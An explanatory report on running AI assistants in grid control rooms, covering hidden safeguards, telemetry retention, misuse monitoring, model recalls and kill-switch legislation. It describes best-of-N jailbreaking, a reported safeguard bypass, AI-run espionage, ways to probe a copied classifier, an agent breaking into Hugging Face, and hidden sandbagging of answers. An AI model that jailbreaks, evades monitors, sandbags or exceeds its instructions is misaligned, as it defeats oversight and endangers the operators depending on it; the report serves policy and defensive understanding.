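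In 2025, Anthropic's general commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using it instead of Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and partner companies to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the episode in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of War. The court found no evidence that the CDC thought the model's limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

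The commercial model's safeguards can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene in real time. Claude Gov's monitor cannot affect the model's answers, and Anthropic cannot see the risk scores it records. A disease agency must ask about dangerous pathogens to do its job, but a filter for the general public may have no information about who is asking.

### What a promise about a model covers

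Anthropic trains Claude to follow a published document of values called a constitution. Under it, Claude should help users as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that Fable 5's hidden safeguards plausibly pushed the model in the opposite direction. Anthropic had trained the model towards one standard and then changed its behaviour at run time.

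Promises about training do not cover changes that a provider makes to a model's answers at run time. Forethought points out that a provider could make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or make an impartial one favour a particular company or government. The provider could apply such a change to a single group or person and withdraw it quickly, so it would be much easier to hide than a change in training goals. Governments could also press a provider that had built tools for steering answers to use them for other purposes.

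Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions, and prominently describe any interventions they do disclose. The pledge would give employees clear grounds to report a breach. Companies could also replace a *model spec*, the document setting out how a model should behave, with a *system spec* that also covers everything around the model. Forethought acknowledges that such promises give fairly weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them.

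Anthropic argued for hidden safeguards on grounds of security and precision. When a filter announces each block, people can try different wordings until one gets through. Making a visible filter withstand this probing takes time. The company said a hidden filter can target a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives. Consistent with this, it warned that users might see more false positives after the reversal.

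However, secrecy also hides the remaining false positives. If a hidden safeguard mistook the utility's question for an attack and weakened the answer, the dispatcher might receive a plausible switching order with a step missing and no warning to check it more closely. After a visible refusal, the dispatcher would know to write the order by hand. A provider could tell users when its filter has intervened without publishing exactly what triggers it, although each notice would still help someone probing the filter.

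Anthropic had disclosed its hidden safeguards in general terms, in an obscure place, but did not tell users when they affected a particular answer. A more prominent general disclosure might satisfy Forethought's proposed pledge and still leave the dispatcher unaware that the provider had altered the draft on the screen. To serve the utility, a system spec would have to require notice with each affected answer.

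### Which grid requests might set off a filter

Fable 5's safeguards are meant in part to stop everyday coders from using it to hack infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Repairing a grid involves much the same vocabulary as attacking one. Anthropic says its classifiers block clearly cybersecurity-related work, such as looking for vulnerabilities, even if its purpose may be defensive. The company's examples are about software, so the chances below are estimates.

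| Legitimate request | What might trigger the classifier | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why a fallen tree set off 40 alarms | Little, since the fault is physical | Low |
| Draft the steps for taking a line's protective relay out of service for repair | Out of context, it resembles an attempt to disable a safety device | Low to moderate |
| Judge whether a breaker really opened or a false signal reported it | Attackers also falsify signals | Moderate |
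| Debug a script that reads messages from a substation controller | The June classifier flags more routine debugging | Moderate |
| Work out from a relay's compiled software why it cut off a healthy line | Anthropic's classifiers block the reconstruction of compiled programs | High |
| Search a controller's software for weaknesses after a suspicious alarm | Vulnerability searches are blocked even when they may be defensive | High |

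The assistant's everyday work falls mostly in the first two rows. Requests would be most likely to fail when staff suspect that someone has tampered with the grid, and staff would then have little time to rephrase them. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, published by the security firm Cisco Talos, warns that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to live incidents.

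The utility could turn on automatic fallback so that Opus 4.8 would produce the draft when a request was flagged, but it would then have to test two models instead of one. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench trials, the fallback model also handled every step after the flagged one. If the assistant worked the same way, one alarm that triggered a flag early in a storm could leave Opus 4.8 drafting the switching orders for the rest of the session.

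For security work that could serve either attack or defence, Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 with access through its Cyber Verification Program. A utility's engineers could apply for this access and send relay software and vulnerability questions to that model, separately from the dispatchers' requests. A dispatcher's question about a false breaker signal would be harder to separate, because the signal may arrive in the same batch as alarms caused by a fallen tree.

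## What telemetry providers collect and what it is used for

A utility must send an alarm to the provider before the provider's filter can screen it, and the provider may keep a copy. That copy is one kind of telemetry. Providers use telemetry to bill customers, trace faults and catch misuse. They say they do not train on business customers' prompts without permission. OpenAI says it has excluded API data from training since March 2023 unless a customer opts in, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit consent.

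### What can flow back

The utility's assistant could produce six kinds of telemetry:

- Prompts and answers contain the alarms, the dispatcher's questions and the draft switching orders.
- Files and tool calls show what else the model consulted, such as a network diagram or a breaker's position. If a tool runs on another company's server, that company receives data too and keeps it under its own rules.
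- Account and usage data show who used the service, when and how much.
- Classifier scores record how suspicious a filter found a request.
- Error reports describe crashes in the client program, and may include some of the text it was handling.
- Licence checks reveal at least that an installation exists and is running.

Privacy promises mostly cover the first two items. OpenAI separates "customer content", such as prompts and answers, from "system data", such as user profiles, usage statistics, billing records and support requests. System data also includes the template that sets which fields a model fills in. If the utility's template had fields for the breaker, the isolation points and the earthing step, OpenAI could store the layout of the utility's switching orders outside the region the utility had chosen for its content.

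### One request from arrival to deletion

Suppose the assistant sends 40 alarms to a hosted model at 2:10 a.m. The provider's servers check the utility's access key and record the account, the time and the length of the request. A classifier screens the alarms, and the model writes a draft that reaches the dispatcher a few seconds later.

By default, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days. These logs may contain the prompt, the answer and the classifier's output. One common way of calling OpenAI's models also stores each response for the developer's convenience, for at least 30 days, unless the developer turns storage off. OpenAI can keep uploaded files until someone deletes them.

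Over the following days, automated systems search the stored traffic for patterns. If these systems flag the utility's alarms, perhaps because a false breaker signal looks like an attacker's work, a person may read them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, only a small group of approved reviewers can read the conversation, and that every access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

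Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Flagged content can be kept for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. Records of a suspected attack on the grid, which the utility has most reason to protect, would therefore be among the records most likely to be kept beyond 30 days.

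### Retention terms and their exceptions

Under *zero data retention*, a provider does not keep prompts or answers after it has processed a request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this only to approved customers and only for some products. Anthropic, for example, offers it for eligible APIs and certain versions of Claude Code.

Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI's servers may hold encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to avoid reprocessing repeated text. The company keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report them. It can also exclude a model from zero retention for a particular customer if it gives written notice. It may then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs that human reviewers cannot access unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead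 keep and read content that its classifiers flag.

Cloud partners add their own settings. AWS's *Data retention* describes a "none" mode in which Amazon Bedrock writes no requests or responses to lasting storage and shares none with the model's developer. Some newer Claude models, which Anthropic calls *Covered Models*, need special permission to work in that mode.

| Service, late November 2026 | Standard retention | Zero-retention option |
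|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; some files and conversations until deletion | With approval, subject to the exceptions above |
| Anthropic's API, other models | Depends on the customer's agreement and settings | By agreement, for eligible products |
| Anthropic's API, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Temporary, for eligible customers |
| Covered Models on Amazon Bedrock | At least 30 days, within Amazon's cloud | Temporary, for eligible customers |
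| Covered Models on Google Cloud | At least 30 days, within Google's cloud | Temporary, for eligible customers |
| Covered Models on Microsoft Foundry | At least 30 days, set for each Azure subscription | Temporary, for eligible customers |

### The 30-day rule for Fable 5

Anthropic introduced the 30-day minimum on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule mainly affected businesses that had zero retention, since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

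Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. A system that discards each request after screening it has no record that the successful one followed a long series of near copies. Espionage campaigns pose a similar problem, because attackers can divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts.

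This is a good argument for keeping some history, but it does not show why 30 days is the right length, since an attacker could send 300 variations in an hour or a patient spy might work for months.

Some customers refused the terms. Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the requirement. According to Windows Central, Microsoft feared that an investigation of flagged content might expose customer data or corporate details to a rival. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms could not adopt the models. A utility with similar obligations would have had to stay on an older Claude model.

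On 1 September, Anthropic relented and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. It offered eligible customers zero retention until the system was ready, but it can change or withdraw this temporary offer, including in response to misuse. Anthropic's data rules also depend on which model a customer uses. If the utility's current model is retired and the replacement is a Covered Model, the utility could have to renegotiate how its alarm data is handled.

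### What monitoring has caught

Threat reports are the main public evidence that providers find serious misuse through usage data. In August 2025, Anthropic described an attacker who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, and then extort them. The ransom demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*.

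Anthropic detected a larger operation in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025).

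In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) confirm that the group compromised critical infrastructure in this campaign. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted 13,873 observations from a summary of each account's activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up signals about the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible impact.

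The Chinese group scored 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. This supports Anthropic's argument for looking at requests together, since no single technique set the group apart.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group with suspected links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, criminals broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Criminals from the same network also stole AI access keys from companies and used one for roughly three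 weeks to attack other organisations.

Monitoring could benefit the utility most directly in a case like the last one. The utility normally uses its key to send alarms and receive switching orders. If someone began using that key to request malware, a monitoring system with a record of earlier traffic could detect the change, even if the utility's staff had noticed nothing.

### What threat reports leave unknown

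These figures count only the misuse that Anthropic noticed. The total number of malicious accounts is unknown, so the 832 could be most of them or a small fraction, and nobody can calculate a detection rate. Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify. The September report likewise presents notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think activity did become more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

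The reports also provide little evidence about the 30-day rule. Anthropic found that the misuse in its September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of copying a model through its answers. Attackers may have avoided Fable and Mythos because of their safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed some attacks. Fable 5 was also available for only part of the period. Testers could measure the rule's value by running mock attacks from ordinary accounts and counting how many more Anthropic caught with 30 days of history than without it.

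Detection may also come too late to prevent harm, as it did in the successful intrusions of 2025. All these cases involve people using a model to attack others, so they don't show how often monitoring reveals that an operator's own assistant has drafted a dangerous order.

### What a month of prompts reveals about a grid

One batch of alarms shows a small part of the network on one night. If the assistant sent 40 batches a day, a 30-day log would hold 1,200 of them, along with the dispatchers' questions and the drafts. Someone who read it all could work out how substations connect, which lines have no second source of supply and which protective relays are awaiting repair. The drafts would show where crews go and how dispatchers respond to a fault. A data diode would keep that person from sending commands into the control network, but it would not limit what the assistant sends to the provider.

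Usage data can be revealing even without any text. If the number of requests jumped from two to 60 in an hour, an observer could infer that the grid was in trouble.

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, a company it used to analyse visits to its API website. The attacker obtained the names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of some API customers. OpenAI said that the attacker had not obtained prompts or access keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. Those customers would have been exposed even if OpenAI had retained none of their prompts. If the customer were a utility, the stolen data would identify the engineers who manage its assistant, and an attacker could send them convincing messages impersonating the provider.

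Courts can also override a provider's deletion policy. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in their copyright lawsuit. The order affected API customers without zero retention, although they had no part in the dispute. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. A utility among those customers could have promised its regulator that logs would be deleted after 30 days and then been unable to keep the promise.

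A foreign government may be able to obtain data even when it is stored domestically. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. Willing therefore advises buyers to ask who controls the encryption keys, which countries can gain access to the infrastructure, and how long the provider keeps data. Location promises may also cover only storage. For example, OpenAI lets customers store content in the United Kingdom but may process it elsewhere. Governments can also receive information without a court order. In June 2026, Anthropic committed to notifying them of significant misuse.

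### Monitoring with less data

Since August 2026, both companies have proposed ways to examine many requests together without letting their staff read them. Anthropic opened its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the customer's cloud account stores the prompts and answers, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic's automated monitor checks them there for suspicious patterns. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers. On Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the monitor.

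The utility's security staff would then look up the conversations and decide whether someone had stolen a key or a dispatcher had only asked about a false signal. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), they report back to Anthropic. The monitor can also flag an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, such as one that exploits a software flaw to enter a database.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends the provider more information. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives each alert's category and severity, but no text, and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can appeal by sharing conversations with OpenAI.

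These systems reduce the risk that curious employees will read the text or that a breach of the provider's logs will expose it. However, the provider's software must still read the text, and the utility must protect the stored copy. These systems also make investigations harder, because a provider's analyst who has read about many attacks may recognise something that a utility's small security team would miss. If an attacker controlled the utility's cloud account, or the misuse came from its own security staff, the people reviewing the alert could hide the evidence.

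In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali considers technical guarantees for such monitors. One is *attestation*, in which hardware provides signed evidence of which software is running. This could show a customer that the monitor does only what the provider promised. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. An update could change what the monitor extracts from the utility's data, so the utility would need new evidence after each one.

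*Aggregation* reduces the data further by sending the provider totals instead of individual records. Suppose 50 utilities each normally have one blocked request a day, and the provider sees only the sum. If an attacker causes 20 extra blocked requests at one utility, the total rises from 50 to 70. The provider might notice the increase, but it could not tell which utility needed help or what the attacker had asked. Separate totals for each utility would show which one needed help, but would again reveal when each one was busy.

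With *on-site screening*, the utility runs the classifier on its own servers and sends out only alerts, or nothing at all, as in Claude Gov, where Anthropic cannot see the risk scores. The alarms then never leave the building for monitoring. But a local classifier cannot connect an attempt at one utility with similar attempts at others. An intruder who copied the classifier could also test variations against the copy until one got through, without triggering an alert. The utility would have to keep accepting classifier updates from the provider as attackers changed their methods.

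## How providers and governments withdraw a model from service

When a provider's monitoring detects someone using a utility's stolen access key to request malware, the provider can revoke the key. This also cuts off the utility's control-room assistant if the assistant uses the same key. The provider makes this decision itself, but a government can also order it to withdraw a model.

### How a provider cuts off access

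Each request to a hosted model includes an access key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer. Once the provider revokes the key, its servers reject requests that use it. The revocation may not take effect everywhere for a few minutes, because servers often store a valid key briefly to avoid looking it up every time. Suspending the whole account disables all the customer's keys.

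A provider withdraws a model from everyone by disabling its *endpoint*, the address and model name to which customers send their requests. It blocks a region by comparing each request's internet address, or the customer's billing country, with a list. Regional blocking is less precise because a utility whose office traffic passes through a data centre abroad may appear to be foreign, and a determined user can send requests through a relay in a permitted country.

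An on-site installation with a revoked licence keeps running until its software next checks the licence. If it checks once a day, the revocation takes effect within 24 hours. Some software also allows a grace period when it cannot reach the licence server. If that period is seven days, a utility that lost its internet connection in a storm could keep using the assistant for that long.

The speeds below are estimates for typical systems.

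| Means | Who loses access | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a key | Any software that uses the key | Seconds to minutes |
| Suspending an account | One customer | Seconds to minutes |
| Blocking a region | Everyone who appears to be there | Minutes |
| Disabling an endpoint | Every customer of that model | Minutes |
| Refusing a licence check | One on-site installation | At the next check, often hours or days later |

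A company that controls the servers can also cut their power or network connection. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial". The hard part is dealing with whatever depends on the model. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is a set of actions to stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and that companies need to decide in advance how to use them.

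A dispatcher will notice a withdrawal, as they would a visible refusal. The danger is that the provider may withdraw the model at a bad time, because it cannot see whether the utility is having a quiet night or dealing with forty alarms and a crew waiting beside a line.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government forced the best-documented withdrawal so far. Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

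CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough location but doesn't establish nationality, since a Canadian working in Ohio is still a foreign national. Verification is even harder when several people use one business account. If all the utility's dispatchers shared one key, Anthropic would have needed to know who was on shift before it could lawfully answer a question about an alarm.

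A provider that had already checked every user's citizenship could have kept part of the service running. But it would hold a list of the people in each control room, which would be valuable to an attacker.

The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said they had offered only verbal evidence. The company complied but objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, the leading developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

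Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described these partners as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 200 firms had had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, so most of them probably had to wait longer. Lutnick's letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

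The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic gave no date for restoring it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, promising only to do so "as quickly as possible". A utility that bought the model through one of these partners therefore had no return date to plan around.

The return came with conditions. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

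- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Fable 5's customers therefore depend partly on an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department that they had no part in. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. An operator abroad could not tell what might cause a second suspension.

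### Effects on operators

The public accounts of the suspension describe no blackout, missed alarm or interrupted hospital service. The timing probably helped, because an operator that followed change control could hardly have tested Fable 5 and put it into service within three days of its release. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, also kept working. Operators would find a suspension a year after release much harder to handle.

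Security teams had more to lose because Glasswing partners used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. Even the first partners to regain access went without it for two weeks. The government's decision to include infrastructure providers in that first group suggests that it saw harm in keeping the model from them. Anthropic did not name the providers, and the term could include cloud companies as well as power utilities.

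The order also affected operators in countries whose governments had no say in it. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article by a law firm, describes the United Kingdom as cut off without warning. Anthropic received the directive at 10:21 on a Friday night, UK time. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

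Governments can also hold back a model without a formal order. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government, at the administration's request. No operator lost a model it was already using, but a utility waiting for GPT-5.6 to replace a model near retirement would have had less time to test it.

### Cut-offs for business and policy reasons

Providers also withdraw models for their own reasons, sometimes with little more notice than the government gave. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude 3 models to Windsurf, an AI coding software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the cutoff by saying it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

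A utility is unlikely to compete with an AI developer, but the firm that built the utility's assistant might. If a rival of the model's developer bought that firm, the utility could lose access to the model. It could look for capacity from other hosts, as Windsurf did, but it would need to test the new host's version of the model before relying on its drafts.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it does not sell Claude, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. An infrastructure operator could therefore lose access after a change of shareholders, even if its control room, staff and use of the model stayed the same.

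### The case for a recall power

A recall power lets a government stop a dangerous model without first persuading thousands of customers to stop using it. If an update made a widely used model omit safety steps from switching orders, many utilities might not notice until someone was hurt. If the provider hosted the model, a single government order to withdraw it could protect all of those utilities within minutes.

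Companies may also be slow to shut down their own models. Vermeer told Hall that their incentives "are just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even when one is easy to build, because they lose business in a shutdown. This is a reason to let someone outside the company decide. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its statement criticising the June directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair and clear process set by law and based on technical facts.

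However, the more useful a model is, the more disruptive it is to stop. Dispatchers who have relied on an assistant for years will be slower without it, and a nationwide order could remove it from every control room during the same storm. A state recall power also gives officials leverage over a company, and therefore over its customers, which they may use for reasons that have little to do with safety. When the government suspended the models, Anthropic was already in a long dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. This does not show that the dispute motivated the Commerce Department, but outsiders had little means of ruling it out because no evidence had been published.

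The security benefit of the June suspension also looks small. The weaker models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the bypass included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published a technical case against it.

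Much of the disagreement is over who should decide and on what evidence. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers' proposals are dangerously unclear about who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

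Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating the severity of a *jailbreak*, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The June technique would score low on the first measure. The company is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, but no government has to follow it. The scale measures only the danger of leaving a model running, so a decision to withdraw one from power grids would also need an estimate of the harm from switching it off.

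### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a US recall bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. It would cover systems that needed more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical means to stop the model, end or suspend users' access and shut the system down.

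The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the agency behind the guidance on AI in control networks, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
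- the system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The June bypass would probably not have qualified, because it involved people misusing a model and caused no known disaster. The government could still have used export controls, because the bill does not replace them.

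The definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of damage and expressly includes a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure. Suppose the assistant repeatedly drafted orders to energise a line that dispatchers had told it to leave dead. An ordinary mistake might not count as pursuing a goal, but a cautious official could read the definition broadly enough to include it. Any government order would have to be proportionate, so it might suspend one account or restrict the model everywhere.

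Under the bill, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. The Secretary must also consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The emergency power has no similar requirement except that its use be proportionate. A company under an order must notify operators as soon as practicable, but the bill doesn't require any warning before the model stops.

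The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also ask a federal appeals court for review. The bill gives these rights to the company that received the order but not to a utility that depends on the company's model. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, so it would have a strong reason to shut the model down before contesting the order.

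Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not cover that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to others. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the mismatch.

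In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Stan (2026) notes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch, a drawback for people who distrust the administration.

A separate Senate proposal has also stalled. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it, according to *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026). Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma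 tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

### The British debate

British lawmakers proposed a broader power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, it would give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system that threatened critical infrastructure.

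The UK government rejected the "kill switch" idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that blocking models in the United Kingdom "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The amendment could still go forward in Parliament but was unlikely to become law without government support.

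The government's objection is strongest when a model attacks Britain from abroad. It is weaker when a model used in a British control room gives dangerous advice, because cutting the model off would stop that advice. But shutting down a data centre is a crude way to do this. A-Team Insight warns that authorities that haven't mapped which services depend on which systems may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling services far beyond the original incident. A domestic order might also stop only one part of a service while the model kept running in another country.

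### Copies that a shutdown cannot reach

A withdrawal does not stop isolated deployments, downloaded open weights or stolen copies. In those cases, a recall is only a notice, and each operator has to read it and switch off its own copy.

Recalling hosted models has limited effect on attackers who can download others. Axios reported that by the time the government restored Fable 5, Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8. Withdrawing a hosted American model may therefore deprive a utility of its assistant while an attacker continues with a downloaded one. A recall can still hinder attackers when the withdrawn model is far more capable than anything available for download.

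Vermeer told Hall that shutting down AI worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do", since defenders first have to know where a system is running. Nitzberg suggested building a shutdown control into data-centre chips. Each chip would stop working unless it received a signal from the authorities every minute. This could stop even a stolen copy of a model, as long as it ran on such chips. But if a storm cut the utility's communications, its assistant would also stop within a minute, and an isolated server could receive the signal only if the utility gave it an outside connection.

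## Deployments the provider cannot reach

A server with no outside connection cannot receive a shutdown signal, silent updates or run-time steering. Armed forces already use language models on isolated networks. A lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of War has produced an unusually detailed public account of how these deployments work and what a developer can still influence once it can no longer reach its model.

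### How a model enters an isolated network

Suppose the utility moves its assistant to its own servers and cuts the servers' last link to the provider. The provider supplies the weights and the software that runs them as files. The utility's engineers scan the files on a separate machine, load them onto a test server and replay past storms. They compare the resulting drafts with the current version's drafts and with orders that experienced dispatchers wrote. If the control room's manager approves the results, someone carries the files to the live servers on a drive and installs them. That version stays in use until the utility repeats the process.

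The Department of War uses a similar process for Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic hands each model to the department or to one of its main contractors. The department and outside cloud companies then test the model's security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of people and with model baselines. Anthropic does not run or supervise this evaluation and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. The department decides whether and when the model enters service.

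Anthropic can update a Claude model only by training a new one that completely replaces it, not by patching it the way a software company patches a program. The department then tests the replacement.

These arrangements prevent Anthropic from reaching the model, but others may still be able to. The department has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners. Whoever administers such a platform could in principle change the model's instructions, read its logs or switch it off. A contractor with those powers is also a provider, so a utility that wants an isolated assistant needs to ask who will run the servers as well as who trained the model.

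### The Pentagon's claim

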